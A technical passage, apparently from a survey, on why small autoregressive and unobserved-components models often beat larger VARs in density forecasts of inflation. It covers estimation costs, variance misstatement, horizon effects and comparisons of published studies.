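A Markov-switching AR switches between a few sets of coefficients, such as one for low inflation and one for high. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) found that such a model gave the high-inflation regime a negligible probability when inflation began to surge in 2021, because it needed observations from the new regime to detect the change. The same study used an AR(4) whose coefficients can change only at a suspected break date, January 2020. This suits a forecaster who has outside reasons to expect a break then, but the coefficients can't adjust to a break at any other time.

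#### Windows and forgetting

D'Agostino and colleagues also estimate constant ARs on a ten-year rolling window, in which every quarter counts equally until it drops out. A one-point surprise moves a 40-quarter average by 0.025 points, compared with 0.22 in the first UC-SV example. When a volatile quarter leaves the window, the estimated variance falls suddenly, although nothing in the economy has changed.

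A forgetting factor discounts old data gradually. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes models in which this factor, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the coefficients drift. A factor of 1 keeps them constant. Each quarter, the forecaster divides her variance for the coefficients by the factor, which makes her respond more to the next observation. In the first UC-SV example, a factor of 0.78 would give the same 22% response. The method is fast because there is no $Q$ to estimate.

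#### Score-driven updating

After each observation, Delle Monache and Petrella update the coefficients and variance in the direction that would have raised the log score of the forecast for that observation. GARCH updates a variance in the same way when the shocks are normal, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* points out. The parameters in Delle Monache and Petrella's model have no random shocks of their own, so researchers can estimate it by maximum likelihood without simulation.

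Delle Monache and Petrella's shocks have a Student-t distribution instead, whose fat tails change how the model responds to surprises. If $\zeta$ is the forecast error divided by its standard deviation and $\upsilon$ the degrees of freedom, the update to the coefficients is proportional to the error times the weight

$$w=\frac{1+1/\upsilon}{1-2/\upsilon+\zeta^2/\upsilon}.$$

With five degrees of freedom, $w\zeta$ is 1.50 for an error of one standard deviation, 1.71 for two, 1.26 for four and 0.92 for six. Beyond about 1.7 standard deviations, a larger surprise moves the coefficients less, because an extreme error is more likely to be a one-off. The variance also responds less than it would with normal shocks, which limits the false volatility spikes that outliers cause in UC-SV. But after a long calm period, when the estimated standard deviation is small, the model would at first also give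 too little weight to a lasting jump in inflation.

#### Observed causes of drift

Hardy and Korobilis argue that random-walk coefficients may adapt too slowly in a crisis. They replace the random steps with a weighted sum of observed indicators, such as measures of uncertainty and financial stress, so that the coefficients can move quickly when the indicators do. Montes-Galdón does something similar for trend inflation, using neural networks to calculate its movements from 122 economic series. A forecaster can then trace a change in the trend to, say, employment or interest rates, which UC-SV doesn't allow. But both approaches depend on the indicators moving early enough, and both need data other than past inflation, which is all the small model uses.

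## Why fewer parameters can earn a higher score at short horizons

A forecaster who adds wages, oil prices or interest rates to a model of inflation has to estimate a weight for each. Her estimates will be partly wrong, which lowers her score. Bao and colleagues split the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a density forecast and the true density into the divergence that would remain with the model's best possible parameter values and the further loss from having to estimate those values. An extra predictor can reduce the remaining divergence but usually increases the estimation loss.

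### The cost of estimating coefficients

Suppose that inflation follows a linear regression with $k$ coefficients, counting the intercept and any lags of inflation, and normal shocks with a known variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster estimates the coefficients by least squares from $T$ observations. Her next forecast error is the shock plus an error due to the coefficients, which has variance $\sigma^2x'(X'X)^{-1}x$. Here $X$ contains the past values of the predictors and $x$ the values she uses for the forecast. The average of this variance over the $T$ past values is

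$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t'(X'X)^{-1}x_t=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,\mathrm{tr}\left[(X'X)^{-1}X'X\right]=\frac{k}{T}\,\sigma^2.$$

If the new values of the predictors resemble the past ones, a forecaster who estimates $k$ regression coefficients from $T$ observations has a mean squared error of about $\sigma^2(1+k/T)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regression error. For normal densities with a fixed $\sigma$, a rise in mean squared error lowers the expected log score by that rise divided by $2\sigma^2$. Estimating the coefficients therefore lowers the expected log score by about $k/(2T)$ per forecast.

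The result also holds beyond regressions. Commenges, Sayyareh and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating a difference between Kullback-Leibler risks by a normalized difference of AIC*, give it for smooth models fitted by maximum likelihood. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) derives the same leading term for Bayesian forecasts, with the prior affecting only terms that shrink with the square of the sample size.

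Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, shows that fitting $k$ parameters raises the log likelihood of the estimation sample by about $k/2$ on average, compared with the true parameter values, and lowers that of an equally long new sample by about the same amount. For an equation with 17 coefficients fitted to 100 quarters, the log likelihood is thus about 8.5 too high in sample and 8.5 too low over the next 100 quarters, on average. The gain and loss are also linked in individual samples, so the more a model has overfitted its sample, the worse its expected forecasts. A researcher who tries many models and keeps the one with the best in-sample fit will therefore tend to choose an overfitted one. Because estimating more parameters lowers a large model's expected score out of sample, Hansen considers it stronger evidence for such a model when it wins out of sample than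 when it fits better in sample.

### The break-even point

Clark and Ravazzolo's VAR uses four lags of four variables, which with an intercept makes 17 coefficients in the inflation equation. An AR(2) has three. With 100 observations, estimating these coefficients lowers the expected log score by $17/200=0.085$ for the VAR and $3/200=0.015$ for the AR(2), so the VAR's extra lags and variables must add 0.070 to match the AR(2)'s score.

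To catch up, the extra predictors have to reduce the variance of the shocks. If each model states its own shock variance correctly, the gain from a lower variance is half the log of the ratio of the two variances, and the VAR breaks even when

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{VAR}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{AR}}}=\exp\left(-\frac{17-3}{100}\right)\approx0.87.$$

The predictors must therefore explain about 13% of the variance that past inflation leaves unexplained. This percentage depends heavily on the length of the sample.

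| Observations | Cost of 17 coefficients | Cost of 3 coefficients | Cut in error variance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.213 | 0.038 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 13% |
| 200 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 7% |

The first row applies to a forecaster who estimates the VAR on a ten-year rolling window. With an expanding window, estimation error lowers the log score by less as the data accumulate. If the window grows from 100 to 200 quarters during the evaluation, estimating the 17 coefficients lowers the score by an average of 0.059 per quarter.

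The extra predictors may have real effects and still not be worth including. Commenges and colleagues point out that a small model nested in a larger one can have the lower expected loss even when it is false, as long as it is not far from the truth. In this example, the small model wins whenever the misspecification from leaving out the predictors lowers its expected score by less than 0.070.

At the extreme, a forecaster can estimate no coefficients. *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Clark, 2009) uses an AR(4) for inflation that gives each of the last four quarters a fixed weight of 0.25, so only the variance has to be estimated. This model's point forecasts were as accurate as those of an estimated model that Stock and Watson had found to forecast well.

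#### When the approximation fails

The formula assumes a sample that is large relative to the number of coefficients, which is already doubtful with 17 coefficients and 100 observations. If the predictors are independent normal variables, estimation raises the mean squared error by about 21% rather than 17%, so it lowers the VAR's expected log score by closer to 0.10.

It also assumes that the model is correct apart from its unknown parameters. For a wrong model, Commenges and colleagues replace $k$ with $\mathrm{tr}(I^{-1}J)$, where $I$ measures how sharply the expected log likelihood curves around its peak and $J$ is the variance, across observations, of the log likelihood's slope at that point. If the model is right, the two matrices are equal and the trace is $k$. In a simulation with a mildly wrong four-parameter model, they found a trace of almost exactly 4. Fat tails can make a bigger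 difference. If a forecaster fits a normal density to shocks that follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the variance parameter alone adds 4 to the trace instead of 1.

Most importantly for inflation, the formula assumes that the future resembles the past. If the coefficients have changed since the estimation period, the loss is larger than $k/(2T)$, and more data from the old period won't reduce it.

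### The cost of a wrong variance

Now suppose that a forecaster has the right mean but states a standard deviation $c$ times the true one. For normal densities, her expected loss in log score is

$$\ln c+\frac{1}{2c^2}-\frac12.$$

For small errors, the loss in score is roughly the square of the proportional error, so overstating the standard deviation by 10% lowers the average log score by only about 0.01. Large errors lower it much more. The last column of the table shows the cut in mean squared error that would offset each loss.

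| Stated standard deviation relative to the truth | Expected loss in log score | Equivalent cut in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 11% |
| 1.2 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 23% |
| 2.0 | 0.32 | 47% |

By comparison, a 10% cut in mean squared error, which most inflation forecasters would be pleased with, earns about 0.05. (Commenges and colleagues give the same formula in terms of variances, but the 0.65 they print for a variance four times too large should be 0.32.)

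Errors of this size are realistic because the size of inflation surprises has varied a lot over time. Montes-Galdón's *Deep-$\pi^*$* estimates that the volatility of these surprises was high in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, 2008 and 2021–22, and lowest in the 1990s.

Clark's results give an idea of how much ignoring such changes lowers the score. He forecast US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate from 1985 to 2008, using the data available at the time. One quarter ahead, 70% intervals from autoregressions with a constant variance contained between 86.3% and 94.7% of the outcomes, depending on the series. With stochastic volatility, the range was 65.3% to 72.6%. If the forecasts were normal and correctly centred, coverage of 86.3% implies a standard deviation about 1.4 times too large, and 94.7% implies one about 1.9 times too large. The formula gives losses of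 0.10 and 0.27, both larger than the 0.085 loss from 17 coefficients.

Tracking volatility can also lower the score, because the model estimates the current variance mainly from recent quarters. If the model's log variance takes steps with a variance of 0.04, the value Stock and Watson use, a rough calculation suggests that the model would lose about 0.04 in log score per quarter when volatility is in fact constant, compared with 0.005 for a single variance estimated from 100 observations. This loss is modest next to the losses of 0.10 to 0.27 that tracking volatility guards against.

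This argument supports models with drifting volatility, whatever their size, so it favours small models only when the larger rival has a constant variance. Clark also added stochastic volatility to a VAR, and the share of outcomes inside its 70% intervals one quarter ahead fell from a range of 73.7–90.5% to 70.5–78.9%. If an AR with stochastic volatility beats a VAR without it, we learn little about the value of the VAR's extra predictors.

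### Why the horizon matters

Recent inflation contains much of the information about inflation in the near future. If deviations from the mean shrink by a fifth each quarter, the latest rate explains 64% of the variance of inflation one quarter ahead, 17% four quarters ahead and 3% eight quarters ahead. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* reports that even a forecast that repeated the last observed rate did surprisingly well, and attributes this to the persistence of monthly inflation.

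Other variables often affect inflation slowly. Suppose that the shocks to inflation have a standard deviation of 1 and that a tight labour market adds 0.2 points each quarter for as long as it lasts. One quarter ahead, a forecaster who ignores it has a mean squared error about 4% too high, which costs 0.02 in log score. By eight quarters the effect has accumulated, her mean squared error is 26% too high and the cost is 0.11. (A fitted autoregression would recover part of this, since past inflation already reflects past labour market conditions.)

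But errors also accumulate as the horizon lengthens. With 100 observations, the standard error of that 0.2 coefficient is about 0.1, and this estimation error lowers the average log score by 0.005 one quarter ahead and by 0.03 eight quarters ahead. A longer horizon therefore increases both the gain from a useful predictor and the loss from a useless or outdated one.

D'Agostino and colleagues' forecasts of US inflation for 1970–2007 show both effects. A three-variable VAR with constant coefficients had a mean squared error 1.15 times that of a no-change forecast one quarter ahead, and 1.93 times for average inflation over three years. With drifting coefficients, the ratios were 0.86 and 0.72. The other two variables, unemployment and an interest rate, were evidently informative about inflation, but the relation was not stable enough for constant coefficients. Rossi cites similar evidence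 that the coefficients of the Phillips curve have changed over time.

A model's long-run mean also matters more as the horizon grows. In Clark's comparison, an ordinary VAR estimated on a rolling window forecast inflation two years ahead with an RMSE 79% higher than the fixed-weight AR's. When he measured inflation as a deviation from long-run survey expectations and used a prior to pull forecasts back towards those expectations, the RMSE was 4% higher than the AR's.

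#### Widening densities

The small models have a weakness at long horizons. Their trend follows a random walk, so their densities keep widening with the horizon. This is correct if the trend drifts. But if a credible central bank has kept the trend fixed, the forecaster in the first UC-SV example reacts too much to each surprise and states densities that are too wide. Her loss is then 0.06 at one quarter and 0.10 at eight quarters.

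Random-walk volatility can lower the score at long horizons more than volatility that returns slowly to a mean. In Clark and Ravazzolo's VARs for US unemployment, adding random-walk volatility raised the average log score by about 0.16 one quarter ahead but lowered it by 0.71 eight quarters ahead. Adding the mean-reverting kind produced the same gain at one quarter and a loss of only 0.12 at eight quarters.

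Part of this pattern comes from a single recession. For US GDP growth, the VAR's gain from random-walk volatility fell from 0.193 at one quarter to 0.060 at eight quarters in the full sample, but only from 0.222 to 0.214 in the sample ending in 2007, before the worst of the recession.

The differences may be smaller for inflation. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* compared a standard drifting VAR with versions in which a few common factors drive the changes in the coefficients. All had similar CRPS values for inflation one and two quarters ahead. The standard version deteriorated at longer horizons, but mostly for output growth and credit spreads.

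### The overlap in year-on-year rates

Short-horizon forecasts of year-on-year inflation look accurate for a reason that has nothing to do with the model. Let $m_t=100\ln(P_t/P_{t-1})$ be the price change in month $t$. The year-on-year rate is the sum of the last twelve monthly changes, so from one month to the next it moves by

$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=m_{t+1}-m_{t-11}.$$

The National Bank of Belgium's *The perils of tracking year-on-year inflation* (2023) expresses the same identity in annualized monthly rates, each weighted by one-twelfth. For a forecast one month ahead, the statistical office has already published eleven of the twelve monthly changes. It has published nine when the horizon is three months and none when the horizon is twelve months.

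If surprises in monthly changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the forecast error for the year-on-year rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 points one month ahead and 0.69 points twelve months ahead. Every competent forecaster's log score is therefore about 1.24 higher at the shorter horizon. But adding the eleven known monthly changes to a one-month-ahead forecast only shifts its density, so if both forecasters do this, the differential between their scores is the same for the year-on-year rate as for the monthly change.

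The overlap can produce a large difference in score if only one of the models uses it. The monthly price change about to drop out of the annual rate, $m_{t-11}$, is also known. When that change was unusual, economists call its effect on the annual rate a base effect. The ECB's *Base effects and their impact on HICP inflation in 2013* (2013) estimated that past movements in energy and food prices would by themselves lower euro area inflation by about 0.3 percentage points between December 2012 and December 2013.

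A no-change forecast of the year-on-year rate ignores this. If monthly changes vary independently around a constant mean, its error variance one month ahead is twice what it needs to be, and its average log score is $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or 0.35, lower than that of a model that forecasts the monthly change and adds up. An AR(2) fitted directly to year-on-year rates makes nearly the same mistake, because its two lags don't identify the monthly price change about to drop out. The simpler model is at a disadvantage here, and using it as the benchmark will make any rival that works with monthly changes look better than it is.

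### Priors, drifting coefficients and timely data

#### Shrinkage

The 0.085 for a 17-coefficient equation assumes that the forecaster estimates every coefficient freely. Most Bayesian VARs use priors that pull the estimates towards simple values, which is known as shrinkage. If the estimate puts weight $w$ on the data and $1-w$ on the prior mean, and the predictors are uncorrelated, each coefficient costs about

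$$\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2d^2}{2T},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the prior mean and the true coefficient, in standard errors. With equal weights and a prior mean that is exactly right, the cost of 17 coefficients falls from 0.085 to 0.021, hardly more than the AR(2)'s 0.015. If every true coefficient lies one standard error from its prior mean, the cost is 0.043. At two standard errors it is 0.106, so a badly chosen prior is worse than none.

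Good priors remove much of the case against large models, partly by making these models behave like small ones. Clark's prior for his VARs assumes that each variable follows an AR(1), with a coefficient of 0.8 for inflation, and lets other variables matter only to the extent that the data support it.

#### The price of drift

Letting a coefficient drift lowers the expected score if the coefficient is actually constant. In the UC-SV example, a forecaster who lets the trend drift when it is constant loses 0.06 per quarter, as much as she would lose by estimating 12 constant coefficients from 100 observations. Counting a drifting model's few parameters in $k/(2T)$ therefore understates its loss. But if the trend moves as the model assumes, a forecaster who uses the average of the past 100 quarters loses about 0.44. An AR with constant coefficients would lose less, because its lags pick up some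 of the movement.

The evidence for drifting coefficients is weaker than the evidence for drifting volatility. Clark and Ravazzolo found no consistent gain from adding drifting coefficients to models that already had stochastic volatility, though they saw slight to modest improvements for US inflation. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compared a Bayesian VAR with and without both kinds of drift. The estimated accuracy of both point and density forecasts was better with drift, but a 90% confidence band ran from a 14.4% deterioration to an 18% improvement.

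D'Agostino and colleagues' results are more favourable to both drift and a larger model. Their drifting VAR's mean squared error for inflation was 17% lower than the drifting AR's one quarter ahead, and 30% lower for average inflation over a year. The VAR's inflation equation has seven coefficients and the AR has three. If the coefficients were constant, estimating four more from 100 observations would lower the average log score by 0.02, which a 4% cut in error variance would offset. Drift makes that loss larger, but probably not large enough to cancel the gain from a 17% cut. When they tightened the prior to allow less drift, the VAR's relative mean squared error one quarter ahead rose from 0.86 to 0.93. These results are for point forecasts, so they don't show which model would have had the better log score.

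#### Information from the current quarter

By the middle of a quarter, a forecaster can use fuel prices and perhaps the quarter's first monthly price figures as well as past inflation. In *Predicting Inflation* (2010), the average error of professional forecasters for US inflation one quarter ahead was 0.69, against 1.08 for a no-change forecast. If both forecasts had densities of the right width, that difference would be worth about 0.45 in log score, several times the score lost by estimating 17 coefficients. The professionals had lost their advantage by two quarters ahead, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.10, and they did no better at longer horizons.

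A quarterly AR may therefore be hard to beat one quarter ahead only for models limited to equally old data. The data a competing model has on the current quarter can matter more than its number of parameters.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations may hold at once. We can separate them by comparing the average log score differential with RMSE, across horizons and measures of inflation, but not from a single differential alone.

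| Explanation | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation cost | Large models trail in RMSE as well as log score, and catch up with longer samples or better priors | Large models with good priors trail by just as much |
| Changing volatility | Small models with drifting volatility lead constant-variance models in log score but have a similar RMSE | The lead is unchanged when every model has drifting volatility |
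| Signal in recent inflation | Extra predictors add little one quarter ahead, even with good priors, and more at a year | Equally old data on other variables help most one quarter ahead |
| Unstable relations | A predictor helps in some decades and not in others, and drifting coefficients help a VAR more than an AR | A VAR with constant coefficients gains steadily throughout |
| Random-walk drift | The small model's lead shrinks with the horizon, and more in log score than in RMSE | The lead is as large at two years as at one quarter |
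| Year-on-year overlap | A lead one month ahead in the year-on-year rate disappears for monthly changes | The lead is the same for both |
| Timely data | Surveys win clearly for the current quarter and soon lose their lead | Small models using only past quarters match them from the start |

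## Forecast comparisons among small models of inflation

In 2001 Atkeson and Ohanian tested a simple forecast of US inflation, which sets the rate for the coming year equal to the rate over the past year. D'Agostino and colleagues recount that this forecast had outperformed structural models, such as Phillips curves, since 1984. Stock and Watson proposed an explanation in 2007. As McDougall (2026) summarizes it in *Adapting to Inflation Uncertainty*, a slowly moving mean and short-lived noise account for most of the behaviour of inflation, which leaves other predictors little to add. The UC-SV model consists of only those two parts.

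Both findings concern point forecasts. Later comparisons of density forecasts let us check some of the explanations in the previous section's table, in particular whether small models gain more from drifting volatility or from drifting coefficients.

### Volatility and drift in US and British forecasts

The most useful comparison for this purpose is by Clark and Ravazzolo, whose study appeared in a journal in 2015. They forecast the quarterly change in the GDP price index with data available at the time, and their autoregressions for inflation use four lags. The US forecasts run from 1985 to the second quarter of 2011, which gives 106 outcomes one quarter ahead. The British ones run from 1990 to 2010 and give 84. (The headings of the British tables say 1985, but the first real-time data are from 1990.)

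The table below shows their full-sample inflation results for both ARs and VARs, converted to a single benchmark, the constant AR. "Drift" means drifting coefficients, and "SV" means stochastic volatility.

| Average log score differential against the constant AR | US, 1 quarter | US, 2 | US, 4 | US, 8 | UK, 1 quarter | UK, 2 | UK, 4 | UK, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR with SV | +0.156 | +0.133 | +0.154 | +0.127 | +0.169 | +0.154 | +0.176 | +0.225 |
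| AR with SV and drift | +0.177 | +0.165 | +0.199 | +0.163 | +0.199 | +0.216 | +0.199 | +0.196 |
| AR with GARCH | +0.014 | +0.045 | +0.044 | +0.052 | +0.151 | +0.112 | +0.040 | −0.077 |
| AR with occasional breaks | −0.171 | −0.176 | −0.058 | −0.268 | +0.062 | +0.195 | +0.297 | +0.288 |
| Constant VAR | −0.011 | −0.032 | −0.054 | −0.081 | −0.054 | −0.167 | −0.269 | −0.410 |
| VAR with SV | +0.064 | +0.051 | +0.101 | +0.057 | +0.133 | +0.080 | +0.027 | +0.029 |
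| VAR with SV and drift | +0.045 | −0.042 | −0.178 | −0.477 | +0.036 | −0.029 | −0.146 | −0.240 |

Adding stochastic volatility to the AR raised its average score by 0.127 to 0.225. Letting the coefficients drift as well raised the score by a further 0.021 to 0.062 in seven of the eight cases and lowered it by 0.029 in the eighth. One quarter ahead, the gain from stochastic volatility alone was 88% of the gain from adding both in the US and 85% in Britain. These shares could be different if drifting coefficients were added first, but Clark and Ravazzolo did not try an AR with drifting coefficients and a constant variance.

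They give no standard errors for these differences. With 106 forecasts, and ignoring any correlation between quarters, a gain of 0.156 is significant at the 5% level if the quarterly score differences have a standard deviation below about 0.82, which is quite likely. For the extra 0.021 from drift to be significant, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.11, which is possible for two such similar models but far from certain.

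#### Point forecasts and widths

The tables also contain RMSEs, so we can divide each gain into two parts. By the conversion given earlier, the logarithm of the ratio of the two RMSEs measures the gain from better point forecasts. The rest comes from how well the densities' widths matched the errors. For US inflation, the two parts are as follows.

| Quarters ahead | AR with SV: total gain | From point forecasts | From widths | AR with SV and drift: total gain | From point forecasts | From widths |
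|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.023 | 0.133 | 0.177 | 0.039 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.165 | 0.038 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.154 | 0.062 | 0.092 | 0.199 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.029 | 0.163 | 0.191 | −0.028 |

One quarter ahead, most of the gain in log score came from the widths of the forecast densities. In Britain all of it did, because the AR with stochastic volatility had an RMSE about 1% higher than the constant AR's, yet its average log score was 0.169 higher.

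But the width gain may not come from tracking changes in volatility after 1985. The constant AR's estimation sample includes the turbulent 1970s. Had the AR used a fixed standard deviation equal to its own RMSE, its average US score one quarter ahead would have been −0.095 instead of −0.224. That improvement of 0.129 is almost the whole US width gain of 0.133 in the table. Nobody could have known the right width in 1985, but a forecaster who estimated the variance from recent data alone might have come close. In Britain, the same correction adds 0.143, compared with a width gain of 0.180, so changes in width within the period did contribute there.

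At eight quarters the drifting AR had better point forecasts, with an RMSE 17% below the constant AR's, but its densities fit its errors slightly less well. We would expect this if random-walk coefficients make densities too wide at long horizons. The normal approximation that Clark and Ravazzolo use for the log score may exaggerate the problem, because a few extreme simulated paths can inflate the variance. Under the CRPS, which is less sensitive to such paths, drift improved on the AR with stochastic volatility by about 10% at eight quarters in the US and by 9% in Britain, where the log score had fallen.

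#### The VARs

With a constant variance, the VAR was only 0.011 behind the AR one quarter ahead in the US. This small gap is unsurprising because Clark and Ravazzolo use a prior that shrinks the VAR's coefficients towards zero. But the gap grew with the horizon in both countries, to 0.081 and 0.410, which is surprising because GDP growth, unemployment and the interest rate should have become more useful as recent inflation became less informative. Either these variables contained little information about inflation in these decades, or their relations with it were too unstable for constant coefficients to capture.

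Adding stochastic volatility to both models widened the AR's lead over the VAR in average log score to 0.092 for US inflation one quarter ahead. Both models then had an RMSE of 0.26 in quarterly terms. Estimation error in the VAR's 17 coefficients cannot be the main reason for this lead, because it would have raised the VAR's RMSE as well as lowering its score. The VAR's densities fit its errors less well, and it's hard to tell why from averages.

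The British results fit the estimation-error explanation better. With stochastic volatility in both models, the VAR's RMSE was 7% higher than the AR's at one quarter and 32% higher at eight. The British estimation sample starts in 1978, so the first forecasts use 48 quarters of data, compared with 120 for the first US forecasts.

The VAR with drifting coefficients had the worst US log score at eight quarters, even though its RMSE was 12% lower than the constant VAR's. It placed about 33% less density on the outcome than the constant VAR did. Its densities were probably far too wide, because all 17 coefficients in each equation can drift over eight quarters.

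#### Alternatives to stochastic volatility

Clark and Ravazzolo conclude that neither GARCH nor occasional breaks has a consistent advantage over ordinary stochastic volatility. For British inflation, however, the AR with occasional breaks had the best score of any model at four and eight quarters, and its RMSE at eight quarters was 23% below the constant AR's. This model allows rare, large changes, which may have suited the abrupt change in policy when Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992.

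For US inflation, the same model had a worse average log score than the constant AR but a lower RMSE and CRPS at every horizon. This could happen if its densities were too narrow and a few outcomes fell far outside them. The US results agree with a finding by Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, cited by Delle Monache and Petrella, that models with small, frequent changes forecast better than models with large, rare ones.

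### The drifting VAR that beat drifting autoregressions

D'Agostino and colleagues judged the VAR more favourably. Their three-variable drifting VAR forecast US inflation better than their drifting AR, and in 1985–2007 alone it did so at every horizon. In those years the VAR's mean squared error was 19% lower one quarter ahead and 40% lower for average inflation over three years.

Clark and Ravazzolo forecast the same price index in real time and also report results for 1985–2007. One quarter ahead, their drifting VAR had a mean squared error 26% higher than that of their drifting AR, a difference opposite in sign to the one in the other study.

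Putting both sets of results in the same unit helps to explain this. The table gives RMSEs for the current quarter's inflation at an annual rate, which is what "one quarter ahead" means in both studies. The studies differ a little in which published figure they take as the outcome, so small gaps between rows from different studies mean little. (One of D'Agostino and colleagues' tables gives the naive forecast's mean squared error as 20.93, a misprint for 0.93.)

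| Forecast of US inflation, 1985–2007 | Study | RMSE, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting VAR, 3 variables, 2 lags | D'Agostino and colleagues | 0.95 |
| Average of the last four quarters | D'Agostino and colleagues | 0.96 |
| Drifting AR, 4 lags | Clark and Ravazzolo | 0.98 |
| Constant AR, 4 lags | Clark and Ravazzolo | 1.01 |
| Constant AR, 2 lags | D'Agostino and colleagues | 1.05 |
| Drifting AR, 2 lags | D'Agostino and colleagues | 1.06 |
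| Drifting VAR, 4 variables, 4 lags | Clark and Ravazzolo | 1.10 |

The successful VAR beat the two-lag AR by 10%, but it would have beaten the four-lag AR by less than 3% and the four-quarter average by about 1%. Quarterly inflation is noisy, and an AR with only two lags can't average out the noise over a full year. Much of the VAR's lead over autoregressions at the one-quarter horizon therefore seems to come from comparing it with a weak AR.

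The other VAR's poor results probably have to do with its size and its prior. Its inflation equation has 17 coefficients instead of seven. D'Agostino and colleagues use a prior that favours very small steps in the drift, and they give it the weight of 32 quarters of data. Clark and Ravazzolo's prior has a single degree of freedom, so it does little to restrain the coefficients. A drifting VAR may therefore need both few variables and a firm prior to compete with a small AR at short horizons.

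The case for the VAR is stronger at longer horizons, and the weakness of the AR doesn't explain why. The drifting VAR's mean squared error was 48% below the naive forecast's for average inflation over three years, but only 9% below for average inflation over one year. Clark and Ravazzolo's figures are not comparable because they forecast inflation in a single distant quarter instead of the average up to that quarter.

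D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2013) ask the same question about structural change in the later journal version of the study. Clark and Ravazzolo cite this work as showing that drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility together improve density forecasts as well, but that doesn't show which of the two was responsible. Barnett, Mumtaz and Theodoridis compared many models with time-varying parameters for Britain and also reported large gains in forecast accuracy over models with constant parameters.

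*Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables under Model Instability*, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's own study of US GDP growth and inflation, matches the division in the table of gains above more closely. Models with changing parameters produced better density forecasts than models with constant parameters, but no better point forecasts. The best single model had both drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility, and combining models did not improve on it.

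### Fat tails and persistent errors

The comparisons so far mostly assume that shocks are normal given the volatility. Delle Monache and Petrella tested that assumption on US consumer prices, using the score-driven autoregressions described earlier and UC-SV as the benchmark. Their data run from 1955 to 2012, and they re-estimated the models as the sample grew.

An AR with four lags had point forecast errors about 15% smaller than UC-SV's, both one quarter and one year ahead, whether its shocks were normal or Student-t. UC-SV did slightly better in the calm years from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, but the Fluctuation test showed no significant change in relative accuracy.

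The assumed distribution of the shocks mattered a lot for density forecasts. Every model with normal shocks, including UC-SV, failed the calibration tests at every horizon because too many outcomes fell in the middle of the forecast distribution. With Student-t shocks, the densities one quarter ahead were well calibrated. At longer horizons, they passed only if Delle Monache and Petrella also kept the long-run mean of inflation between 0% and 5%. The estimated degrees of freedom were between 4 and 6, which implies much fatter tails than a normal distribution.

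A single extreme quarter can distort a model with normal shocks more than one with Student-t shocks. In one quarter of the 2008 financial crisis, consumer prices fell at an annual rate of about 9%. In the model with normal shocks, this figure raised the estimated standard deviation from about 2.7 percentage points to between 7 and 12, and changed the coefficient on the previous quarter's inflation from about 0.8 to −0.5. With Student-t shocks, the standard deviation rose only to about 4.5. If the true standard deviation had stayed at 2.7, a normal density with a standard deviation of 7.4 would lose 0.57 in expected log score in the next quarter, and one with 4.5 would lose 0.18.

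Delle Monache and Petrella report that their Student-t models also produced substantially better densities than UC-SV and a drifting VAR with stochastic volatility. The advantage over models with normal shocks held for two other US price indices and for consumer prices in the other G7 countries. So UC-SV is hard to beat at the centre of the distribution, but a small model with fat tails can produce better densities for volatile series.

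Clark and Ravazzolo found less benefit from fat tails. They added Student-t shocks to their VAR with stochastic volatility, fixing the degrees of freedom at 5, 10 or 15. For US inflation, the version with 5 degrees of freedom scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than the version with normal shocks at all four horizons. The GDP price index is smoother than consumer prices, so it has fewer extreme quarters for fat tails to explain. Their approximation of the log score also ignores the shape of the tails, so a model does not score higher for getting that shape right.

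#### Univariate models across twenty series

*Macroeconomic real-time forecasts of univariate models with flexible error structures*, by Trinh, Zhang and Hou, makes a wider comparison that gives some idea of how often small models win. They forecast 20 US series from 1999 to mid-2022, three of which are price indices (for consumption, imports and producers' goods). They used seven autoregressions, seven unobserved components models and five VARs, and recorded which model had the best average log score for each series.

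One quarter ahead, a univariate model was best for 19 of the 20 series. The model that was best most often, for 14 series, has the same random-walk trend as UC-SV but a more flexible error. The error's shocks have fat tails and stochastic volatility, and part of each shock carries over into the next quarter. Plain UC-SV, whose noise lasts only one quarter, was not the best for any series at that horizon.

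Counting winners has drawbacks. Fourteen of the 19 models are univariate, so a randomly chosen winner would be univariate about 74% of the time. Univariate models won 95% of the time one quarter ahead, which is well above that rate, but 80% four quarters ahead, which is not far above it. A count also gives a win by 0.001 the same weight as a win by 0.5, and wins on related series, such as employment and hours worked, aren't independent evidence.

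The VARs with stochastic volatility were also at a disadvantage because a single factor moves the volatility of all their variables in proportion, whereas each univariate model estimates its own volatility. A year in which output is volatile and prices are stable would favor the univariate models. Point forecasts depend much less on how volatility is modeled, and the univariate models still had lower RMSEs in 90% of the one-quarter comparisons, so this restriction is unlikely to fully explain their advantage.

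The counts support the idea that drifting volatility matters most at short horizons. Models with a constant variance had the best log score for only one series in 20 at a horizon of one quarter, but for five in 20 at eight quarters.

### British inflation from 2016 to 2025

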